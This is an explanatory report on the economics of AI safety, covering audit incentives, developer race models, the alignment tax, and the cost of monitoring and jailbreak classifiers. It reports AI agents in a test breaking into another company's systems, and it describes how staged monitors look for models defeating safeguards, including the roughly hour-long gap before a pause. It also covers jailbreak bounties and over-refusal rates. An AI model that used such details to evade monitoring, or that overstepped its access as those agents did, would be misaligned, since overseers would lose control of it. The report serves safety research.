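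The audit must also keep careless developers out. A careless developer that passes by mistake can charge $100 instead of $40, a gain of $60. If it has a chance $p$ of passing, applying is worth 60p - 15 dollars on average after the $15 fee, which is positive when $p$ is above 25%. So the audit works only if it fails at least three-quarters of careless systems. A cheaper audit has to be more accurate, because a lower fee deters fewer careless applicants. At a fee of $3, the chance of passing by mistake has to be below 5%.

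A certificate that is too easy to get can be worse than none. TRUSTe (now TrustArc) sold privacy certificates to websites, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cites evidence from 2009 that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, and want rules that stop companies from shopping around for lenient auditors. Even so, they don't think auditors can yet reach the highest assurance level in their scheme, which would rule out significant deception by the company.

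The audit also has to change what buyers do. Erlei and colleagues tested this in a simulated market where participants made decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and could delegate each one to an AI system from a pool of ten, some of which were lemons (low-quality systems). When participants knew nothing about individual systems, they used AI too little if lemons were rare and too much if lemons were common. Showing them each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons.

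Participants with full information, who saw both measures, avoided the lemons but delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They did about 20% worse than if they had delegated everything. The experiment tested accuracy and data quality, not safety, but it suggests that developers may struggle to recover the cost of an audit from customers.

Accuracy also matters directly to the person using the system, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe AI system could fall on other people. A buyer who knows this may still pick the cheaper product. An audit can tell buyers how safe a system is, but it does not remove their incentive to buy the cheaper one when others bear the harm.

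### Two developers deciding whether to check

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of an AI race. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, a developer that cuts safety improves its chance of winning, which encourages its rivals to do the same.

A small example shows how this works. Two developers are about to release competing systems, and each can run a full set of safety checks or skip them. These payoffs are invented, in millions of dollars:

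- Each developer earns 75 if they release at the same time.
- The checks cost 15.
- A developer that skips them while its rival doesn't releases first, and takes 15 of the rival's earnings.
- Each skipped set of checks costs both developers 10 on average, because an accident would damage the whole industry.

| | B checks | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | A earns 60, B earns 60 | A earns 35, B earns 80 |
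| **A skips** | A earns 80, B earns 35 | A earns 55, B earns 55 |

A earns 20 more by skipping the check, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both skip and each earns 55, although each would have earned 60 if both had checked.

Checking is financially worthwhile if skipping it brings an expected penalty of more than $20 million. A fine slightly above $20 million is enough if inspectors catch everyone who skips, but it has to be above $80 million if they catch one in four. Customers could create the same incentive by paying over $20 million extra for a system that has passed the checks, provided they can tell which systems have passed.

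These remedies make different people pay for safety. If the fine works, both developers run the checks to avoid it, and each bears the $15 million cost of its own. With the premium, customers pay the two developers more than $40 million in total for checks that cost $30 million.

If an outside auditor charges each developer $3 million, the gain from skipping rises to $23 million, and the penalty or premium has to rise with it. Both developers still prefer a binding agreement, because each would earn $57 million instead of $55 million. But if the fee is above $5 million, they would prefer no audits.

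Suppose each skipped set of checks also causes an average of $30 million of harm to other people. Checking is then worthwhile for society even if the auditor charges each developer up to $35 million. Liability could also change the developers' decision, because skipping would no longer be profitable if they had to pay for more than two-thirds of that harm.

The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the penalty. *To regulate or not* (2019) models developers who share a market in proportion to their speed. Unsafe developers are faster, but with some probability they are caught and earn nothing in that round. Suppose there are two developers, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, and safety costs a tenth of the market's value. Against a safe rival, a safe developer gets half the market minus that tenth, or 40%. An unsafe developer gets 60% if it isn't caught. A one-in-three chance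 of being caught reduces this to 40% on average, so any higher chance makes safety the better choice, even before counting the cost of accidents.

#### When it is enough to know what the rival is doing

Penalties aren't always necessary. Suppose each developer's expected accident losses are 40, rather than 10, if one developer skips its checks, and 50 if both do. A developer that skips alone now earns 50, which is less than the 60 it would earn by checking. But if its rival skips, it earns 25 by skipping too and only 5 by checking. Each developer therefore does better by matching its rival's choice. Outside verification that convinces each developer that its rival is running its checks could be enough by itself.

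Two 2026 papers find a similar split in more elaborate models, in which firms choose how fast to develop under a shared risk of disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Two firms that are level with each other can't sustain a permanent slowdown. *Racing to Ruin* finds that when the risk is high relative to profits, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't observe each other well, this becomes a war of attrition, with each waiting for the other to give up. Verification alone is therefore most useful when developers already believe the danger is serious. If they think it is small, they need some other reason to slow down.

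*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players responded to what their opponent had just done, and chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. The players weren't running AI companies, but the result suggests that a safety rule is hardest to enforce on whoever is behind.

### Whether cheaper computing power makes AI safer

Real developers don't just check or skip. They decide how much to spend on safety and how much on performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this choice for developers who buy computing power at a price $r$. Each developer uses an amount $X_p$ for performance and $X_s$ for safety:

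$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

Here $p$ is performance and $s$ is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so $s = 9$ means odds of nine to one, or a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the developer is at safety and at performance. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give the returns to extra computing power. The parameter $\theta$ represents the alignment tax. When it is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe.

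A developer's chance of winning, $q$, is its share of total performance. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, and $\sigma$ is the chance that none does. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster, and each developer loses $d$ if there is one. After paying for its computing power, a developer therefore expects to earn

$$q\sigma - d(1-\sigma) - r(X_p + X_s)$$

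Jensen and colleagues found that when developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if $\theta > \alpha/\beta$ and less likely if $\theta < \alpha/\beta$. This is because doubling a developer's computing power for both purposes multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by $2^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and $\theta = 1.5$, this factor is 0.84, so a 90% chance of avoiding disaster falls to about 88%. With $\theta = 0.5$, it is 1.19, and the chance rises to about 91%.

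In this model, developers might spend more on safety as the danger grows, but the extra spending doesn't fully offset the danger. Suppose two identical developers have $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, $\theta = 1.5$ and $d = 0.5$ (again invented), with the other constants set so that in equilibrium there is a 90% chance that neither causes a disaster. Each then puts 22% of its computing power into safety. If computing power becomes about 470 times cheaper, that share rises to 50%, and each developer spends about 80% more money on safety. Yet the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 81%, so a large safety budget is weak evidence that a developer's systems are safe.

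The result depends on strong assumptions. Developers make their choices once, at the same time, and know everything about each other. Computing power is the only input, and safety improves with it according to a power law. Jensen and colleagues had much less evidence that safety follows a power law than that performance does. They checked their claims by solving the model for many combinations of values rather than proving them.

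In this model, a large enough subsidy for one developer reduces the risk of disaster to any desired level, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can increase the risk. This can happen even when the subsidy goes to a somewhat more safety-conscious developer, because its rival cuts corners to keep up.

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the three, suggests that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better than changing prices alone. The discount would reward the careful choice directly, but it requires a credible audit, which the model doesn't include. Developers in the model already know how safe everyone is, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of finding out.

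### The cost of checking an AI agent's work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put the cost of finding out at the centre of their model. They compare what it costs an AI agent to do a task with what it costs a person to verify the result. The cost of doing the task falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is

$$c_H = \frac{w\,t}{S}$$

where $w$ is the expert's wage, $t$ is how long it takes for the truth about the result to emerge, and $S$ is the expert's experience. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code won't compile, while an investor may wait years to learn whether backing a company was a mistake. Experience helps because an expert can often predict the outcome without waiting for it.

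A task is safe to hand over to an AI agent if the agent costs less than a person and verifying its work costs less than the user will pay for verification. The dangerous tasks meet only the first condition. Suppose an agent can draft a contract for $2, a lawyer would charge $300 to review it, and the client will pay at most $100 for a review. The client may well use the contract unreviewed.

Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the difference between the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply and the share that people can afford to verify. They expect the gap to widen because computing power can grow very quickly, while people gain experience slowly, partly by doing the routine work that agents are taking over. In the simplest version of their model, experience eventually settles at a level proportional to the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice.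 If automation halves that time, experience eventually halves too, and verification costs twice as much at the same wage. When experts check agents' work, they also produce corrections and records that developers can use to train better agents, so they help to automate their own work.

Markets may also supply too little verification. A company that checks its agents carefully bears the whole cost, but other companies benefit from the tools and precedents it creates. If it also pays for only part of the harm its agents do, it has even less reason to check. Catalini and colleagues argue that strict liability and compulsory insurance would make companies willing to spend more on verification.

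Having AI verify AI is the obvious way to save money. Catalini and colleagues warn that if the verifier shares blind spots with the AI it checks, more work would appear verified while the system drifted further from what people wanted.

In Catalini and colleagues' model, drift is proportional to the measurability gap, and using AI as the checker multiplies drift by a penalty for correlated errors. If AI checkers shrink the gap to a quarter of its size, drift halves with a penalty of 2, stays the same with a penalty of 4, and becomes 2.5 times as fast with a penalty of 10. Catalini and colleagues assume that the penalty is much larger than 1, but they don't measure it. Their formula supports the warning only if the penalty is larger than the factor by which AI checkers shrink the gap.

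The formula for verification costs also assumes that people do the checking, which isn't true of computer-checked proofs. Catalini and colleagues accept that checking is easy in some fields, including mathematics and protein folding. Their argument applies mainly to work such as business strategy, where a mistake may stay hidden for years.

The checker in this model may work for the company that uses the agent, so the model gives no reason to prefer an outside reviewer.

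### Taking computing power from customers or from research

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a developer that divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research, and capability research (work on making models stronger), and examines whether more compute for safety should come from customer service or capability research. The model doesn't cover outside review, but a regulator that imposed such a division would need a way to verify it.

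The model covers a period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, with 50% of computing power going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The danger rises as AI becomes more capable, but safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger from then on.

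If the computing power for safety comes from customers, stronger models still arrive on time, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, stronger models arrive later. Safety knowledge then has more time to grow before each one appears, but the world also spends longer with each dangerous model. Customers also lose, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that become available when capability research ends.

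Whether computing power for safety should come from customers or capability research depends mainly on how many of the freed chips can serve customers. In the baseline, it should come from customers if they will receive more than 63.5% of computing power after the period ends. If all the freed chips can serve customers, they will receive 95%, so it should come from their share. If none can, customers stay at 45%, and some should come from capability research as well.

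Gan's main calculation allows for customers losing 11.5% of the service they would have received over the period, or about 2.1 months' worth. If the developer raises safety's share of computing power to a constant 14.8%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it uses the same allowance mostly at the start, the probability falls to 51%. In that case, safety's share starts at more than a third and drops back to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Early safety work is more effective because the knowledge it produces protects against more of the danger to come, and because customers lose less while models are weaker and chips are fewer.

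If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the same policy reduces it to 14%. This is essentially the same result as before, because Gan adds up the danger over the whole period and converts the total into a probability, and the policy reduces that total by just under half in both cases.

#### Which of these numbers anyone has measured

The important inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, an organisation that forecasts AI development. In the same example, the project estimates that the probability would fall to 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped that risk. Gan treats this system as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start and uses it to work out how productive safety research is. The fall from 75% to 51% therefore depends heavily on the project's estimate of how much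 a different policy would help.

Gan also assumes the starting division of computing power, how the danger grows, and a tenfold increase in research speed over the period. Gan assumes that the danger ends when the period does, but also considers a version in which it continues. In that version, a regulator is unsure how safety research works and faces the same limit on lost service. The best constant division Gan found for this regulator leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

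One of the few real figures available may reverse the answer. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of the company's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. In the model, capability research becomes the cheaper source once its share passes 64%, whatever happens to the freed chips. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

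Other evidence is weaker. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety, but the estimate covers one week and relies on best-effort labels. Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, so it is harder for an auditor to decide what counts as safety. The model measures lost service and contains no prices, so it can't show who would pay more.

### Costs that one developer can avoid but all of them can't

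In the two-developer example, if only one developer skips the checks, it saves $15 million and comes out ahead. If both skip them, each saves $15 million but loses $20 million to accidents. Either developer can therefore gain by avoiding the cost of checking, but only if the other still pays it.

This holds only if each skipped set of checks costs each developer more than $7.5 million in accidents. If that loss were $5 million, both developers would earn $65 million by skipping the checks, and only the harm to other people could justify them.

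Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies a larger version of the problem, in which three developers go through the same dangerous period. They get through it in 18 months when they race and in 69 months under a common rule that serves their joint interests. The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one developer follows the rule, the others slow down only partly, so the risk falls much less.

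Safety work without a speed limit also achieves less in this model. Requiring every developer to put 25% of its computing power into safety reduces the probability of catastrophe only to 54%. Audits can lower the risk if they lead to better safety work, but they don't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from going faster. Gan applies this reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 that includes audits but no limit on speed.

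The 18 months is an input to the model, so comparing it with 69 months does not give an estimate of how much competition speeds things up. Gan chose how strongly developers respond to competition so that the model would reproduce the 18 months. If the period were shorter than about 13 months, no strength of response would make racing developers devote half their computing power to research, as the model assumes they do.

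The models can therefore show when a developer would pay for checks and when it would do so only if its rivals had to pay too, but they can't show how much it would pay. Developers can measure some of the missing numbers, such as the running cost of a monitor or the length of a delay. Whether a developer would gain by skipping the checks depends on the expected loss from a catastrophe that has never happened, which is much harder to measure.

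## Experiments on whether alignment training makes models worse

The performance tax is much easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe. In the usual experiment, researchers score a model on standard tests of mathematics, reading, coding or general knowledge. They then train it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or both, repeat the tests, and call any drop in scores the tax.

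The result depends heavily on which model the training starts from. Studies report an "alignment tax" both for teaching a raw model to answer questions and for teaching a finished assistant to refuse more of them, although these are very different kinds of training.

### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, and ranked answers it had produced. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to steer GPT-3 towards answers the second model rated highly.

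Reinforcement learning lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, and on translation from French to English. OpenAI then mixed some of the original pretraining into the reinforcement learning, so that the model kept training on ordinary text. This made the declines smaller on every test. The HellaSwag score ended above GPT-3's, but the scores on DROP, translation and a later version of SQuAD stayed below GPT-3's. OpenAI also tried a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, but this made the answers less preferred and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD.

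Much of the tax in these experiments came from the model forgetting abilities it had before alignment, which a developer can partly prevent. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that the tax grew as training pushed the model further towards what people prefer. The best balance between alignment and retained abilities came from averaging the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) from before and after alignment, which takes almost no computing power.

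The training runs were cheap too. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing for the imitation stage and 60 for the reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a computer that does $10^{15}$ operations a second.) That makes

$$\frac{4.9 + 60}{3640} \approx 1.8\%$$

Leike, one of the two leaders of the InstructGPT team, guessed in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. This can be consistent with the 1.8% figure, which covers only the final training runs, because Leike also counted the researchers' work, the software, and hiring and managing the contractors. If a unit of computing cost the same in both projects, the final runs were at most 36% of InstructGPT's development cost at the low end of Leike's guess, and at most 9% at the high end. An outside review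 also consists largely of people's time, so computing records would understate its cost in the same way.

### Small models lose and large ones gain

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tried a milder method at Anthropic. They put 14 example conversations with a polite, accurate assistant before each question, and compared models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters (weights). On two tests of Python programming, the small models did significantly worse with the examples, apparently because they found them confusing. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better with them.

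Models of every size scored slightly lower with the alignment prompt on Lambada, a test of predicting how a passage ends. But changing the test's format moved the scores much more than the prompt did, so a tax of a point or two may be weak evidence about a model's ability. Askell and colleagues also warned that more intensive alignment methods might carry a larger tax.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported "severe" alignment taxes on small models, which scored worse on general tests after the training. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on nearly all of these tests when the questions came without worked examples. With worked examples, they scored about the same before and after training.

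This suggests that alignment training mainly taught the large models to recognise what they were being asked to do, which worked examples also teach. Scores before and after training depend on both what a model can do and what it readily does when asked, so training can raise a score without adding knowledge.

Bai and colleagues warned that researchers who study only small models could reach the wrong conclusions about large ones. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) also found that the tax shrinks with size in the OLMo and Gemma model families. It measured the tax as how much further alignment training moves a model from professional writers' level of unpredictability. Most experiments on the safety tax use models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they may exaggerate the loss in the largest systems.

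### The safety tax in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, revived the worry. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. One version used DirectRefusal, a dataset whose responses contain a brief thought and then a refusal. The other used SafeChain, whose responses contain long reasoning before the answer. The accuracy figures below are averages across three tests of mathematics and science, and the last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

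| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal reduced accuracy by more than reasoning training had increased it. On one of the three tests, a mathematics competition with only 30 questions, the model went from 12 right answers to 4. The losses on the other two tests were also large, so the small sample doesn't explain the result.

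Two other reasoning models of the same size lost about 15 points each on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, after training on DirectRefusal. When trained on SafeChain instead, DeepSeek's model lost 1 point, but its harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%. The third model, LIMO, lost 8 points and became no safer.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their experiment is too crude to establish that. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight chips and included no mathematics or science to preserve the model's reasoning ability, although mixing in earlier training data had already worked for InstructGPT. The experiment does show that safety training can greatly damage a model even when the development tax is very small.

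### Explaining and reducing the loss

SafeChain's examples came from a relative of the DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues guessed that this was why the DeepSeek model lost so little. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, using s1.1-7B, a smaller version of the same reasoning model. Ordinary safety training cut its average accuracy from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%, depending on the dataset. They then had the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training it on them.

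Rewriting the DirectRefusal dataset raised accuracy after training from 18.5% to 48.7%, while average safety fell from 99.5% to 96.3%. Rewriting a second dataset, R1-ACT, raised accuracy from 21.1% to 42.3% with no loss of safety. Rewriting a third, STAR-1, raised accuracy by only 3.4 points. Unfamiliar wording therefore explains much of the tax in some cases but little in others, and even the best result was 9 points below the original model. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively, which suggests that it already had the ability to refuse and that much heavier training may be unnecessary.

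Two similar methods train a model on text it generates itself. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Erichson and Dong, 2026), the model writes answers during training, and a frozen copy of it with extra safety instructions corrects them word by word. At all five model sizes tested, this gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than training on another model's answers, and it helped the smallest models most. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model generate its safety examples in advance, which takes much less time.

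*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) restricts how safety training can change a model's weights, and reports that the model reasons nearly as well as before and is about as safe as after unrestricted training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) starts earlier, adding alignment material to the text a model first learns from, with a marginal effect on its general abilities.

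The most ambitious attempt comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, who trained models of 1.5 to 671 billion parameters on safety and reasoning together. At each step they calculate $g_s$, the change in the weights that would most improve safety, and $g_r$, the change that would most improve reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety change that points against reasoning:

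$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

For example, suppose a model has only two weights, reasoning improves in the direction (1, 0), and safety improves in the direction (−1, 2). The product $g_s \cdot g_r$ is −1, so the method changes the safety step to (0, 2). The model still becomes safer, though more slowly, and the step no longer worsens its reasoning. This guarantee holds exactly only for infinitely small steps, and it covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training data.

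Average scores on five general tests barely changed, going from 45.9% to 47.4% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.5% to 64.8% at 7 billion, and from 73.4% to 73.8% at 14 billion. The largest model, DeepSeek-R1, fell from 86.6% to 85.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Training it took 1,024 chips, so part of the performance tax may have become a development tax, although the model was also about 20 times as large as the one Huang and colleagues used.

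### Losses that the usual tests miss

Sun and colleagues' figures on false refusals don't support their claim that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax. They gave the 7-billion-parameter model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Before safety training, the model refused 4.7% of them. Afterwards it refused 47.7%, or 22.3% with extra training to prevent false refusals. Judging by the matching safety scores, the 64.8% average on general tests belongs to the version that refused nearly half. These requests are deliberately confusing, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use. Still, refusing legitimate questions is a loss of performance that mathematics tests don't measure.

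The measured loss of ability also depends on which tests are used. *Beyond SFT* (2025) cites earlier work in which safety training on STAR-1 largely preserved scores on competition mathematics but noticeably lowered them on graduate-level science.

Alignment training can harm agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, much more than tests on single questions show. If a model wrongly refuses 5% of steps and any refusal ends the task, it fails about 40% of ten-step tasks. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested models trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. A defence called SecAlign reduced Llama-3-8B's completion rate on 97 tasks from 86.6% to 63.9%, and Mistral-7B's from 50.5% to 1.0%, or one task.

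Meta's version of the defence completed 85.6% of the tasks, only 1 percentage point below the undefended Llama-3-8B. Meta built it on the newer Llama 3.1, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the defence. Even so, the gap between 1% and 86% shows that a defence of this kind doesn't have to make an agent useless. The loss depends on the model and on how well its developer does the training.

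Training after pretraining can also make a model's answers less varied. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared ten answers to each of 200 questions. The raw version of Qwen3-14B gave ten equivalent answers to 1% of the questions, and the aligned version to 28.5%. The figures for aligned Llama and Mistral models were 5.5% and 1%, so this effect also varies greatly between developers. Less varied answers could make comparing a model's repeated answers a less useful way to catch errors.

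The loss of variety matters most to users who can make many attempts at a problem. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts was right. With few attempts, models did better after post-training than before it. Among the largest models, however, the raw versions overtook the trained ones at about 22 attempts and were clearly ahead at 128. The raw versions were also far less consistent, so a person who wants one dependable answer should still prefer the trained model. The raw versions' advantage helps users who can easily identify the right answer, for example with a program that checks mathematical proofs. For these users, better verification increases this part of the alignment tax.

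*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety tests fail, concludes that the evidence favours measuring safety and usefulness together over assuming that a loss is unavoidable. Measuring both would expose a method that protects test scores by making the model refuse harmless requests more often.

### The case for a negative tax

The best evidence that the benefits of alignment training can outweigh its drawbacks is that people preferred the resulting models. Ouyang and colleagues' raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often on tasks where the answer had to come from a given text. Leike adds that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT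 to base models of similar size.

Leike measures the alignment tax in extra inference compute. If that compute is proportional to model size, the small aligned model needed less than 1% of GPT-3's compute to beat it, which is a tax of about −99%. This result applies only to raters' overall preferences on the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers sent, and the small model can't have known everything GPT-3 did.

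*The case for a negative alignment tax* also cites a survey of more than 100 alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. Saying the two goals are compatible is a much weaker claim than saying alignment makes models better.

Leike himself raised the main objection, that the preference scores leave out content restrictions and other safety measures, which may add a tax of their own if the model refuses legitimate requests. Bai and colleagues likewise point out that InstructGPT wasn't trained to be harmless. Its success shows that people want a model that does what they ask, and companies would pay for that part of alignment anyway.

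Training a model to be harmless can conflict with training it to be helpful. When Bai and colleagues trained models to judge answers only for helpfulness, those models did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Larger models were better at learning both, and assistants trained on both were very helpful and much less harmful than those trained on helpfulness alone.

Few companies would now sell a raw model to the public, so a safe assistant should be compared with an equally helpful one without the safety training. The case for a negative tax is much weaker in that comparison. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions, but a developer could sell them one and still skimp on safety training whose benefits go mostly to other people.

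### Training costs and verification costs

Even a perfect method of alignment training wouldn't determine how much time and money verification takes. An audit doesn't change a model's test scores, so a model that performs no worse after alignment training may have had six months of outside review or none.

The experiments include safety tests, but these are a very limited form of verification. The researchers who trained the model usually choose the questions, and another model grades the answers. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) examined 16 alignment benchmarks and found none that tested whether a model helps its users verify what it tells them. It also found that instructions that raised one model to the top score for this kind of help had no measurable effect on another, so developers can't assume that one model's result applies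 to other models.

After ordinary training on R1-ACT, Xie and colleagues' model averaged 98.4% on three safety tests but gave harmful answers to 40% of the questions in a fourth. The fourth test used different questions and a different grader, so the fault might lie with the model or with one of the graders. Someone would have to read the answers to find out, and that would take the same amount of work even if the training had not affected the model's reasoning.

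## What monitoring and safeguards cost to run

A developer may pay for an audit once per model, but it pays for monitoring every time the model runs. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures for this running cost, each measured on its own system. Both systems are independent of the model they check but not of the developer.

### OpenAI's estimate of 20%

In 2026, AI agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some training and monitoring much more of what its models do internally. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

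The monitoring works in stages, with fewer cases and a higher cost per case at each one:

1. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) that it produces.
2. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators, which use more computing power as a case escalates. They examine what the model did with its tools, whatever reasoning is available, and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
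3. The most serious cases go to people on the safety, security and research teams.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the alert is about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Even if both targets are met, a model could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system detects the concern.

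The requirement covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, for example to run code. It also covers all inference with tools for Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI had previously concentrated on the workloads it considered riskiest.

The 20% applies only to monitored inference, which is part of what a developer does with its chips. Reinforcement learning, for instance, alternates between inference, in which the model attempts tasks, and updates to its weights. If a share $s$ of all the developer's compute goes to monitored inference, the total overhead is

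$$0.2 \times s$$

Monitoring adds 2% to the developer's total compute if $s$ is 10%, and 12% if $s$ is 60%. OpenAI has not published the true share. It says the overhead varies substantially between workloads but gives no range.

Some press coverage overstated the figure. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes it as a fifth of a computing cluster. Even if a cluster ran only monitored inference, monitoring would take a sixth of its compute (0.2/1.2).

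The 20% also leaves out the salaries of the people at the last stage, but they may see very few cases. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor checked tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, or roughly seven a day, and many came from staff testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level.

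That monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, and they might well miss a problem subtle enough for the monitor to miss.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's figures are for a narrower job, stopping people from using its Claude models to help make weapons. The models have safety training against this, but users can sometimes get around it with specially designed prompts, called jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added two models to catch what the training misses. One checks what the user writes, and the other checks Claude's answer as it appears and can cut it off. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples it generated from written rules about what to allow and block.

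The first prototype was very hard to jailbreak, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which would have made it useless as a product. An improved version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to less than 5%. It increased inference compute by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of conversations, or 19 in a sample of 5,000.

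However, the evidence of strength and the evidence of low cost come from different systems. Outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, not the cheaper version, whose rules covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's rules, which also cover biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. The rate of wrong refusals therefore depends heavily on how much a safeguard has to look for.

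The 23.7% is also an estimate. Sharma and colleagues calculated it from a random sample of real queries, using an estimated cost per token and assuming an efficient implementation.

The outside testing was cheap. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of its test questions. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, and Anthropic paid out $95,000. That is about $20 an hour, which is very little for skilled work. The rate was so low because Anthropic paid mainly for successful attacks, so testers generally weren't paid for failed ones. The $95,000 excludes the time Anthropic's staff spent building the test, choosing the questions and grading the results.

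### Why the cost fell

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described a replacement that refused 0.05% of real traffic. Anthropic estimates this replacement would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4.0.

Most of the saving came from no longer giving every conversation the full check. If a first check costs $c_1$ per conversation and passes a share $f$ of conversations to a second check that costs $c_2$, the average cost is

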